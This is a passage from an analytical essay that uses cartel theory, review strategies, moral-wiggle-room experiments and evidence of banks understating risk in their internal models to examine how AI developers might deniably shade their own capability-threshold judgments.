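A cartel is the classic example of people who know one another's motives and still hold one another to an agreement. In *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982; journal publication 1984), firms agree to produce less so that the price stays high. Keeping this promise harms customers, but the problem of enforcing it is the same.

Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. All of them see the market price, which falls when a firm secretly overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price and keep output low as long as the price stays above it. When the price falls below the trigger, they start a price war, in which each firm produces as much as it would without a cartel. After a fixed number of periods, they return to low output.

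A firm that overproduces earns more that day but makes a price war more likely. If the trigger is high enough and the wars last long enough, the risk outweighs the gain and nobody overproduces. So when the price falls below the trigger, every firm can infer that the others kept to the agreement and demand was weak. They start the war anyway, because if they excused low prices, a firm could overproduce and expect no punishment. Price wars therefore break out from time to time even in a cartel whose members never cheat.

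Evidence from a real cartel only partly fits this account. Economists have often tested it on the Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railroads that fixed prices in the 1880s. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reviews this work, including a 1994 study by Glenn Ellison. That study found that the railroads came close to acting as a monopoly when they cooperated, and identified several events that set off price wars. But the punishments Ellison estimated were too weak to deter cheating, and there were signs of secret price cuts, which should not occur if the theory is right.

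The same method can discipline a firm that its customers know to be normal. Suppose they buy the expensive version until somebody gets a bad meal, buy the cheap version for a fixed number of periods, and then start again. The firm works hard only while they buy the expensive version. The table shows how long the punishment must last if the discount factor is 0.95 and hard work produces a good meal 90% of the time.

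| Chance of a good meal when the firm slacks | Highest average payoff for a patient firm | Punishment needed after a bad meal | Share of periods in which the firm works hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.86 | 2 periods | 83% |
| 50% | 1.75 | 4 periods | 71% |
| 70% | 1.50 | 15 periods | 40% |

The payoffs come from the earlier formula of Cripps and colleagues, 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*), where *p* is 0.9 and *q* is given in the first column. A hard-working firm has the same amount of bad luck in every row. But as slacking becomes harder to detect, each lapse adds less to the risk of punishment, so customers need a heavier punishment to deter it. When *q* reaches 80%, the formula gives a payoff of 1, which the firm can get by always slacking. Punishment no longer helps, and customers buy the cheap version every time.

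The firm's payoff is a poor guide to how well it treats customers. In the equilibrium mentioned earlier, the firm works hard with probability one half in every period. In the first row's case, customers always buy the expensive version after a good meal, but only about a quarter of the time after a bad one. The firm earns 1.86, slightly more than under the two-period punishment, but customers average 1.5, compared with about 2.67 under that punishment.

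Regulators who treated AI developers this way would penalise a company whenever a released model proved more dangerous than the company had judged, even if its judgment had been reasonable. The penalties would have to be heaviest where the outcome is the weakest evidence of how carefully the company decided.

Pressure to avoid looking bad can also destroy good conduct. Mailath and Samuelson present a model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which only the expert knows what a customer needs. For example, half the cars brought to a garage need a new engine and the rest need a tune-up. The mechanic wants to do the right job, but customers think there is a small chance that this mechanic always fits a new engine.

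After replacing the engines of several cars that needed it, the honest mechanic starts to look like a cheat, and one more new engine would drive away all future customers. The mechanic is then tempted to do a useless tune-up instead. Customers foresee this and stop coming sooner, so the temptation also arises sooner. The same reasoning applies to every earlier car, back to the first, and if the mechanic is patient enough, nobody ever hires them. This result holds even though mechanic and customer want exactly the same thing, but it depends on customers learning nothing more once they stay away.

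An AI company could face a similar temptation. If it honestly finds one model after another to be below a capability threshold, observers may begin to suspect that it would never find a model above the threshold. It might then declare a harmless model dangerous to show that its tests are meaningful.

### Judging a run of results together

Observers can punish fewer honest actors if they wait until they have seen more results. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, worked out how an employer could do this when it can see whether each job succeeds or fails but not how hard the worker tries. During a review phase, the employer pays the same wage for success and failure and counts the successes. If the total reaches a pass mark, a new review phase begins. If it falls short, a penalty phase comes before the next review, and both sides do only what suits them in the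 short run. Radner called these arrangements review strategies.

In the table's hardest case, a meal is good 90% of the time with hard work and 70% of the time without it. Customers who punish every bad meal punish a hard-working firm 10% of the time and a slacking one 30% of the time. If they instead review 100 meals at a time and require at least 80 good ones, a firm that always works hard fails less than one review in 1,000, while one that always slacks fails about 98% of them.

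Occasional slacking is much harder to catch. A firm that slacks in one period out of ten would still pass that review more than 99% of the time. A longer review can have a stricter pass mark, because luck averages out over more meals. In a review of 10,000 meals with a pass mark of 8,900, a firm that always works hard fails less than once in 1,000 reviews, but one that slacks in one period out of ten almost always fails.

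In a long review, a worker who has already reached the pass mark can coast until the end, and an employer who sees this coming may want to end the review early. In Radner's equilibria, the worker deters the employer from doing so by threatening to do only what pays in the short run if the employer departs from the agreed wage. Long reviews also delay penalties, and impatient people care little about distant penalties. Radner proved that if both sides are patient enough, review strategies can bring them as close as they like to the best outcome they could have reached if effort were visible.

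The employer must also care about the future. One-time customers buy the expensive version only if they expect the firm to work hard that day, regardless of what would benefit later customers. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) shows how this restricts what can happen in equilibrium. In the firm-and-customer game, a firm that customers know to be normal cannot earn more than the limits in the table, no matter how customers combine the signals.

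Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* that keeping the running score secret brings only a small gain, even though it might seem to prevent coasting by leaving workers unsure whether they had passed. They compared arrangements in which an employer or mediator privately collects the signals with ones in which everyone sees them. Under a condition on how well the signals distinguish different people's actions, the waste shrinks at roughly the same rate in both cases as people become more patient.

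With AI developers, the greater difficulty is that there are few decisions to review. If a company makes four threshold decisions a year, collecting 100 for a review would take 25 years. Regulators could review smaller, more frequent acts, such as whether the company ran each promised test on time, but good results on those might be weak evidence of how it handles a close threshold decision.

### How people behave in noisy games

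Laboratory experiments test whether people can sustain cooperation without being given a strategy. Aoyagi and Fréchette had pairs of students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. After each round, a random draw decided whether the game continued, and games lasted ten rounds on average. The players never saw each other's choices, only a shared number that tended to be higher when they had cooperated. They knew how chance affected this number.

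Aoyagi and Fréchette compared five levels of noise, ranging from none to so much that the number carried no information, and added a game that lasted a single round. In theory, players could sustain some cooperation at the three lowest levels and none at the two highest. Cooperation fell as noise rose, but less steeply than the theoretical maximum, with players cooperating less than that maximum at low noise and more at high noise. As they gained experience, players came to cooperate more when noise was low and less when it was high.

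The players' strategies were simpler than Green and Porter's price wars. At all but one level of noise, the rule that best fitted the data was to cooperate if the latest number was above some cutoff and defect otherwise. A player following this rule defects after one bad signal but cooperates again after one good one.

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) kept the payoffs fixed and changed only what players learned about past actions. Some players saw those actions exactly, some shared a noisy public signal, and others each received a noisy private signal. Players sustained cooperation in all three conditions. With noisy signals, they used more complex strategies and were more lenient, which partly offset the harm from the noise.

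Lenient players can do well on average under noisy observation, even though ignoring a first defection lets a partner defect once without punishment. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied games in which chance sometimes reversed a player's choice, in most sessions one time in eight. Partners saw the resulting action but not the original choice, so any defection could have been an accident. In sessions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies did not retaliate against a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing a later one.

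The students in these experiments knew how noisy the signals were and faced the same choice repeatedly. Outsiders who judge an AI developer also have to estimate the noise, often from information the developer supplies.

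## Experiments on selfish choices that can be excused

In the reputation models, the normal firm lapses because it has calculated that lapsing is profitable, and noise lowers the cost of lapsing. Experiments suggest that an excuse can also tempt people to act selfishly when nobody could punish them anyway. In most of these experiments, strangers deal with each other once and anonymously, so a selfish choice loses them no future business. Many people still choose fairly when the effect on the other person is obvious, but fewer do so when the situation offers an excuse. Researchers use the term "moral wiggle room" for features of a situation that let people act selfishly without appearing selfish to others or themselves.

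### One choice and three excuses

The term comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, in which Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006; journal issue 2007) gave students a choice between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous recipient. The selfish option paid the chooser $6 and the recipient $1, while the fair option paid each $5. When everyone knew all the payments, 74% of choosers took the fair option.

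The experimenters then offered the same payments in three versions that each supplied an excuse:

- In the hidden-payoff version, choosers knew which option paid them $6, but not what the recipient would get. There was an even chance that the recipient's payments were swapped, which made the $6 option better for both. Choosers could find out by clicking a button, at no cost.
- In the two-decider version, two choosers shared one recipient, who got $1 only if both chose selfishly. Either chooser could guarantee the fair result.
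- In the version with a computer, the computer picked an option at random if the chooser took too long. The recipient never learned who had made the choice.

| Version | Number of choosers | Share who chose selfishly |
|---|---|---|
| All payments known | 19 | 26% |
| Hidden payoffs, when the $6 option hurt the recipient | 16 | 63% |
| Two deciders | 20 | 65% |
| Computer may choose first | 29 | 55% of those who chose in time |

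In the hidden-payoff version, 44% of choosers never clicked the button to see the recipient's payoff. When the $6 option hurt the recipient, everyone who hadn't looked chose it, compared with 25% of those who had looked. In the version with a computer, 24% of choosers took so long that the computer decided for them.

Anyone who simply wanted the recipient to do well would have clicked, since looking was free. Spiekermann (2013) points out in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that the results therefore contradict theories in which people care only about how much each person ends up with. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people choose fairly in the basic version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair. The groups were small, but the rate of selfish choices at least doubled in all three versions.

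### "It was chance"

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, studied an excuse that closely resembles noise in the reputation models. Each chooser divided $20 with a recipient, and the two were not anonymous. With a probability that both knew, a computer replaced the chooser's division with its own, which was equally likely to favour either side. A recipient who got nothing could not tell whether the chooser or the computer had made the division.

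*Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* (Regner, 2016) compares such studies. When the computer never intervened, 30% of choosers were selfish, and when it intervened at least half the time, about 70% were. Andreoni and Bernheim also predicted that selfish choosers would copy whatever ungenerous amount the computer sometimes imposed, and their experiments confirmed this. If the computer's ungenerous division left the recipient a dollar instead of nothing, choosers tended to give a dollar too. People who cared only about money would have given nothing in either case, so these choosers were paying a dollar to hide their selfishness.

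People can also blame their circumstances. Spiekermann describes an experiment in which Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner recruited 701 members of the public through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Choosers had either €1,000 or €3,000 to share. When recipients would not learn how much the chooser had, 7.6% of choosers with €3,000 gave exactly €500, half of the smaller sum. When recipients would learn the amount, only 2.6% did. So a small minority pretended to have less than they had.

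Chance can hide individual lies even when it is obvious that some people in the group lied. Hua (2025), in *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design*, ran pilot sessions in which people earned more for reporting a higher roll of a die. When the die was part of the experiment's own software, only 2 of 46 people appeared to misreport. When another 54 people rolled their own dice, the reports were too skewed for everyone to have been honest, but any one person who reported a six could have rolled it.

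### "I did not know"

The hidden-payoff version has had the most follow-up research, partly because the original result has innocent explanations. Clicking takes a little effort and delays payment, and people tend to judge harm caused by inaction less severely than harm caused by action.

Larson and Capra (2009) removed these differences in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. They recruited 54 students, half of them as choosers, and replaced the button with two paper folders. Choosers had to open one or the other, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what.

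The result held up. When all payments were known, 78% of choosers were fair, but only 22% were fair when the selfish option hurt the recipient and they could avoid finding out. About half chose not to find out, and all of them took the larger payment. Of the few who looked and saw that it would hurt the recipient, 60% also took it. Larson and Capra suggest that these choosers may have felt less guilty because recipients could not tell whether they had looked.

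Many other researchers have repeated the experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collected ignorance rates from 14 published studies with 3,332 participants. The rates ranged from 16% to 73%, and 45% of all participants stayed ignorant, almost the same as in the original experiment. Some people avoided the information even when doing so cost them money.

Letting people avoid information about how their actions affect others appears to reduce generosity less than the first experiment suggested. In *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis, Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants from many studies. When the information was easily available but optional, 40% of people avoided it. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when experimenters gave it to them,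 compared with a difference of about 37 points in the original experiment.

People sometimes stay ignorant for reasons other than having an excuse. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment by Christine Exley and Judd Kessler that included a condition in which choosers had no image to protect. Concern for their image explained some of the ignorance, but inattention was also a major cause. A few people avoid seeing the payments because they want to be generous and the payments might tempt them to be selfish.

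The meta-analysis does contain evidence of excuse-seeking. People who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were told them, according to Medical Xpress (2023). We would expect this gap if some people who are generous when told would have preferred not to know. But inattentive people might also be less generous for other reasons, so the gap does not prove a motive.

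Small changes in presentation can greatly affect how many people choose to stay ignorant. In one of Zachary Grossman's earlier experiments, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fewer still when they saw the information unless they declined it. Time pressure makes ignorance more common, and cheaper information makes it less common. Some experiments found no effect, including one with Norwegian participants and another on charitable donations. Grossman and Hua conclude that wilful ignorance is robust but that much of its variation remains unexplained.

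### "It could be read that way"

People can also know all the available facts and interpret them in their own favour. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, let choosers pick between a roughly equal division and an unfair one, which gave the recipient a smaller amount that depended on a lottery. Choosers picked the unfair option more often when the odds of the lottery were ambiguous than when they knew the recipient had a 50% chance of winning.

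People normally dislike ambiguous odds, so one would expect the reverse. In an earlier version of the study, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, Haisley and Weber attributed the result to a bias among choosers, who estimated the recipient's prospects more favourably when the lottery's odds were ambiguous.

People can also use risk with known odds as an excuse for selfish choices. Regner describes an experiment in which Christine Exley asked people to choose between certain amounts and lotteries, with the money going either to themselves or to a charity. People treated both kinds of risk alike when they did not have to trade off their own money against the charity's. When they did, they became warier of lotteries that paid the charity and less wary of lotteries that paid them. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior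 in Charitable Giving*, found that people gave less when a donation's costs or benefits were ambiguous. But they also found that excuses mattered about as much when the odds were known, which suggests that any uncertainty may serve as an excuse.

Rules also leave room for interpretation. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which each participant prepared ten letters for posting. Konow credited choosers with more money per letter than he credited recipients, and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. The choosers then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average. Next, they divided money between two other people with the same unequal credits, with nothing to gain themselves. They still tended to favour the person with the higher credit, whereas people who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally. Among the choosers whose decisions fit the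 theory, 39% showed this bias. They seem to have come to believe in the version of fairness they had just profited from, although they may also have identified with the person in their own former position.

In a study by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, which Spiekermann also describes, one person proposed how to split $10 with another, who could reject the proposal and leave both with nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8 or let a coin toss decide between the two. Most proposers and recipients agreed that the equal split was fair and the $8 split was not. But 81% of proposers considered the coin toss fair, compared with 51% of recipients. Proposers guessed that 76% of recipients would consider it fair.

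A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold has to interpret both the evidence and the rule. It might have to judge whether mixed test results show that the model could help an amateur build a weapon, and how much help counts as "significant" under the framework. Haisley and Weber's experiment comes closest to the question about evidence, because its choosers had to judge odds that nobody had given them. Bicchieri and Chavez's comes closest to the question about wording, because people with different interests disagreed about what fairness allowed. But the choosers in these experiments had not promised to follow a written rule, and they did not have to defend their interpretations to experts.

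### When the other person has shown trust

In most of these experiments, the recipient has done nothing to earn the chooser's consideration. A developer that publishes a safety framework asks the public to rely on it, which might create a stronger obligation. Experimenters have examined this possibility with trust games, in which one person takes a risk by letting another decide how to divide a larger sum.

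Joël van der Weele, Julija Kulisa, Michael Kosfeld and Guido Friebel concluded in 2014 that having an excuse to be selfish, or "moral wiggle room", does not affect whether people repay trust. In their experiment, which Regner summarises, the first player had €20 and could send some or all of it to the second. The experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the second player returned either two thirds or nothing. In one version, as in the experiment by Dana and colleagues, a computer might decide if the second player waited, and the first player would not learn who had decided. The share of selfish second players was 62.5% without this excuse and 60.9% with it. Only 2 out of 256 waited long enough for the computer to decide.

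Regner reached the opposite conclusion with 202 participants and a game closer to the original. The first player could take a safe $2 each (in the game's units) or let the second player choose between $5 each and a selfish split of $6 and $1. The table shows how often second players chose the selfish split. In the last row, the computer replaced half of all decisions at random, no matter how quickly the player chose.

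| Version | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No excuse | 1 of 16 (6.25%) | 3 of 16 (18.75%) |
| Two deciders | 9 of 20 (45%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Computer may choose first | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Computer replaces half of all decisions | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 1 of 16 (6.25%) |

In round one, every excuse significantly increased selfish choices. In round two, none of the differences was significant at the 5% level. Regner treats round one as the main result because playing it may have influenced choices in round two. The effect may fade as people get used to the situation, but the experiment doesn't test this cleanly, because most of the second players in round two had played the other role in round one.

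Regner suggests that van der Weele and colleagues found no effect because so many of their participants were already selfish. In the other studies Regner compared, between 59% and 78% of people chose selfishly once they had an excuse. In van der Weele's experiment 62.5% did so without one, so the rest may be people whom no excuse would sway. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and Regner's own comparison depends on a group in which one person out of 16 was selfish. Another experiment, by Regner and Astrid Matthey, found that 40% of the people who normally repaid trust took advantage of an excuse, but Grossman and Hua list a 2022 trust experiment that also found no effect. The evidence that excuses weaken people's response to trust is therefore less secure than the evidence that they reduce giving to strangers.

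### Excuses to others and to oneself

An excuse can mislead other people or the person who uses it. Andreoni and Bernheim's choosers deliberately copied the computer's ungenerous division and relied on the recipient not knowing that they had. Spiekermann distinguishes this from cases in which people shape their own beliefs, as Konow's choosers seem to have done. Those choosers' bias persisted when they had no money at stake, so it probably wasn't just an excuse for the recipient to hear.

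The version in which a computer may choose first can partly separate the wish to avoid looking selfish to others from the wish to avoid looking selfish to oneself. A chooser who wants only to fool the recipient can quickly pick the selfish option, because the recipient will not know who picked it. Waiting for the computer gives only a 50% chance of the larger payment, but the chooser avoids making a selfish choice. About a fifth of second players in Regner's experiment ran out of time, similar to the 24% in the original study. Some may just have been slow, but Regner takes the number as a sign that people also want to avoid looking selfish to themselves.

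Other attempts to separate these motives have produced conflicting results. Tho Pesch (2023), in *Understanding moral wiggle room*, describes an experiment by Grossman that varied what others would learn and how likely the chooser's decision was to count. It found that people cared how others saw them, but found no sign that they cared how they saw themselves. Other researchers have found image effects in completely anonymous settings, with nobody else to impress. Hua reports finding no evidence in earlier work that people form self-justifying beliefs in advance, and registered a further experiment in July 2025 to test whether they form them afterwards.

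There may also be no deception. Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest that some people sincerely think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know the other person would otherwise lose out. On this view, someone who doesn't look is following a lenient rule, although one could still ask why they find it convincing.

Company staff who have talked themselves into a favourable reading of test results would sincerely deny breaking a commitment, and their emails might contain nothing to contradict them. The threat of punishment might also influence them less than it influences the normal type in the reputation models, which knows when it is lapsing. Yet the model they tested would be as dangerous to the public as if they had broken the commitment knowingly. A theory of deniable breaches therefore does not need to assume that anyone acts in bad faith.

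### From students to companies

A company deciding whether to release an AI model differs in many ways from a student deciding whether to take an extra dollar, most obviously in the stakes. Few of these experiments involve large sums. Even the *Die Welt* experiment paid only one randomly chosen pair out of about 350, so a share of €3,000 was worth less than €10 on average when people made their choices. These studies can show that excuses change behaviour, but we can infer little from a 15.6-point fall in generosity about how often a company would break a rule if doing so were worth billions.

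Organisations may make excuses easier to use. They can spread responsibility for a release across testers, lawyers, executives and a board, much as it was spread between the two deciders. Regner cites five studies in which people behaved more selfishly when they could delegate responsibility to someone else. Spiekermann argues that people can more easily maintain biased beliefs that everyone around them shares. This could affect a company whose staff all expect to benefit from a release.

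But companies also face pressures that these experiments mostly leave out. The students never have to explain their choices, whereas a developer may have to justify its decision to a board, a regulator or outside researchers who can examine its reasoning. Some of its employees may object. Lawyers could discourage a selfish choice by warning managers that their excuse is weak, or make it easier by helping them write a better excuse.

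A few experiments have added observers or advisers, with mixed results. Grossman and Hua report that the prospect of punishment or unwanted information from a third party can affect how many people stay ignorant. But Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber found that ignorance can still protect people from blame. In another study, people with relevant information competed to advise the choosers. Choosers who preferred not to know picked advisers who kept quiet, so informed advisers barely changed how generous people were. An AI developer that selects its own outside evaluators could likewise pick ones who keep quiet, though evaluators with a reputation to protect may be less willing to do so than anonymous laboratory participants.

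## Firms that measure their own risk: evidence from banking and accounting

Banks show how firms use discretion when it is worth billions. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own models to estimate some of their risks, and a bank that reports less risk may operate with less of its shareholders' money. Outsiders usually can't tell at the time whether a low estimate is an honest forecast, a mistake or a way around the capital rules. But researchers can later check thousands of estimates against loan defaults and trading results.

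### How a bank's estimate sets its capital requirement

Banks lend mostly borrowed money, much of it from depositors. The rest comes from shareholders and is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout tempt banks to take too much risk.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, agreed its first capital rules in 1988. They required a bank to hold €8 of capital against an ordinary company loan of €100, however safe the company was, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to riskier companies. The committee's second set of rules, Basel II, took effect in 2007 and let banks estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula converts this probability into a risk weight,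 and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by that weight.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) give an example from German data in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. The median company had an estimated default probability of 0.38%, so an unsecured loan of €100 had a risk weight of about 65% and required €5.19 of capital. At an estimate of 0.54%, it would have required €6.09. The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in the estimate reduces required capital most when the estimate is already very low.

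Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it for this purpose. The bank had to show it had used the model internally for at least three years, and had to check the model against actual defaults every year. But the estimates could reflect judgments that a supervisor could hardly verify, such as how well a company was managed.

### Predicted and actual defaults

Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 large ones adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. During that period, the same bank reported default probabilities both for loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates and for loans whose requirement did not.

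Banks that lend to the same company all estimate the chance that it will default within a year. Behn and colleagues therefore compared estimates for companies that had borrowed from two banks, only one of which needed more capital if it reported a higher probability. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. Between 2008 and 2012, banks put the average default probability at 1.8% for loans whose estimates affected capital and 2.6% for loans whose estimates did not. Actual default rates were slightly higher in the first group, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year compared with 1.9% to 2.6% in the second. The first group's estimates were too low in every year, through a recession and a recovery, so an unexpected downturn cannot explain the error. The table divides the loans in the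 first group into four groups of equal size.

| Default probability the bank reported | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 at the reported probability | Capital per €100 at the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

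If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

There is some evidence that the banks knew about the extra risk. They charged average interest of 8.8% on loans whose risk estimates affected capital requirements and 7.9% on the others, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company. However, the researchers had to infer interest rates from other records, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The staff who set the rates may also have known things that the risk model left out, so the higher rates do not prove that anyone deliberately falsified an estimate.

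A less damning explanation is the winner's curse. If several banks make honest but imperfect estimates of a company's risk, the most optimistic bank needs the least capital and can offer the best terms. It makes the loan, and only its estimate is recorded. The recorded estimates will then be too low on average, even if no bank has deliberately lowered its own. Behn and colleagues could not rule this out, although they thought the interest rates were evidence against it.

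The underestimation came mainly from new loans. When a portfolio moved to the new rules, banks did not cut their default estimates for existing borrowers, a change supervisors would have noticed easily. But by 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. The winner's curse could explain this, but so could loan officers leaving unfavourable impressions out of the model, much as people in laboratory experiments read ambiguous odds in their own favour.

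### Bad luck or understatement

Regulators can check a bank's trading desk faster. Each day, the bank reports its value at risk, a loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If it reports $50 million and loses $60 million, it has had an excess loss. Capital requirements rise with the reported figure, so a bank can hold less capital by reporting a figure that is too low, but it will then have more excess losses.

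An honest bank can expect 2.5 excess losses in a year of 250 trading days. If each day's result is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *k* excess losses is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. This calculation underlies the committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which sorts banks into three zones. Up to four excess losses in a year puts a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone. The table below uses probabilities from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the current version, which calls the yellow zone "amber". The second column assumes that trading results follow a normal distribution.

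| Share of days the reported limit really covers | How far the limit is too low | Expected excess losses | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (honest) | 0% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 12% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 19% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 29% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An honest bank lands in the yellow zone through bad luck about one year in nine, and has a 68% chance of at least one such false alarm over ten years. A bank that understates its limit by 12% stays in the green zone in 44% of years. Lowering the cut-off would flag more understating banks but also more honest ones, and the committee acknowledged that no single cut-off keeps both errors low. Supervisors should therefore ask a bank in the yellow zone for more information about its model before they act.

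An honest bank has exactly five excess losses in 6.7% of years, while a bank whose limit covers 98% of days has exactly five in 17.7% of years. By Bayes' rule, observing five makes the odds that the bank is understating its risk about 2.6 times as high, which is a reason to ask questions but far from proof.

A longer count would reduce both errors, as with Radner's long reviews. If supervisors counted excess losses across 1,000 trading days and questioned any bank with at least 15, they would wrongly suspect an honest bank about 8% of the time and miss the 98% bank about 10% of the time. But collecting the results would take four years, and the bank might change its model in the meantime.

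The penalty for too many excess losses is mild. Supervisors multiply the bank's risk measure by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.7 after five excess losses and by up to 2 in the red zone. Going from 1.5 to 1.7 raises the capital requirement by 13%, which roughly cancels what a bank saves by setting its limit 12% too low. The committee chose the increases with this kind of correction in mind. But the bank keeps the whole saving whenever it stays in the green zone. If the requirement is proportional to the reported limit, the bank in the 98% row still holds about 4% less capital on average than an honest one. Deterrence therefore depends largely on the trouble of dealing with supervisors and the risk that they will forbid the bank to use its own model.

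### When capital is scarce

A bank has more to gain from a low risk estimate when it is short of capital. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested whether this affects the trading risk that banks report. They used 497 quarterly observations of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Their method relies on the fact that a bank that trades more aggressively should report a higher loss limit but still exceed it on only one day in 100.

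When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more excess losses in the following quarter. The average was 0.54 per quarter. Begley and colleagues calculated that an increase this large corresponds to a limit about 20% too low, similar to the 97% row in the table.

The banks overstated their risk before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and understated it during the crisis. An honest bank should have about 0.63 excess losses per quarter, but these banks averaged only 0.09 between 2002 and 2006, so their limits were too cautious. During the crisis, the average rose to 1.65, a rate that would give the typical bank between six and seven in a year and put it in the yellow zone. The Swiss bank UBS had 25 in a single quarter.

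A crisis can make even honestly built models fail. It also makes failures cluster, which violates the back-test's assumption that days are independent. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own usual record. Even so, banks unprepared for the crisis may have lost capital and had failing models at the same time without misreporting any figures.

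To address this objection, Begley and colleagues looked at banks close to the line between green and yellow. A bank with four to eight excess losses in the past three quarters could expect to end the year in yellow anyway, so it had less to lose from another. Such banks averaged 2.38 excess losses in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks that could expect to stay green. They argue that the incentive changes sharply at the line but the quality of the models does not.

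This test is weaker than it looks because only 24 observations were on the yellow side, and a model that has just failed four times is more likely to fail again even if the bank is honest. However, the gap remained about as large among banks with two to seven recent excess losses. The link between excess losses and falling capital is better evidence because it uses many more observations and appears within the same bank over time.

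Banks may understate their risk through technical choices that are each easy to defend to a supervisor. Begley and colleagues found that banks with less equity raised their reported limits less in response to recent market turbulence. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on the methods banks use to calculate the limit, including how many years of market history the model uses. They found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods.

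In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) found a similar link with capital in lending. They used American records of large loans that several banks had made jointly. Fifteen banks reported their own estimates of the probability that these loans would default, and Plosser and Santos compared each estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, the most optimistic bank reported probabilities 25% below the median and the most cautious one 69% above it.

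Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a median estimate of 0.7%. The link was weaker for borrowers listed on a stock exchange, because more information about them is public, which leaves a bank less room to take a favourable view. The link also held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect some banks always being relaxed about risk.

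This study compares banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so the optimistic banks could in principle have been right. Plosser and Santos have indirect evidence against this. Estimates by banks with little capital explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that these banks knew things about their borrowers that they left out of their estimates.

Disagreement between banks about a loan's risk is not by itself a sign of shading. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks and found that their default probabilities for the same loans differed widely, but that only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute such differences partly to the banks' credit models and private information, as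 well as to their incentives.

In the German data, banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities than other banks did for the same company in the same year. The underestimation reversed in the quarter of loans from the best-capitalised banks, and it was larger at banks that earned more of their income from lending. But larger banks understated risk less than smaller ones, although they could have spent more on finding ways to do it.

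Incentives do not clearly predict which borrowers' risk banks will underestimate most. Behn and colleagues found the greatest underestimation for the safest borrowers, and explained that a small reduction in estimated risk saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found that a shortage of capital affected estimates most for the riskiest borrowers, and explained that a larger reduction is needed there to save the same amount. Both explanations rely on the same formula, and because incentives can account for either pattern, finding one of them gives the theory little support.

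### Profits just above zero

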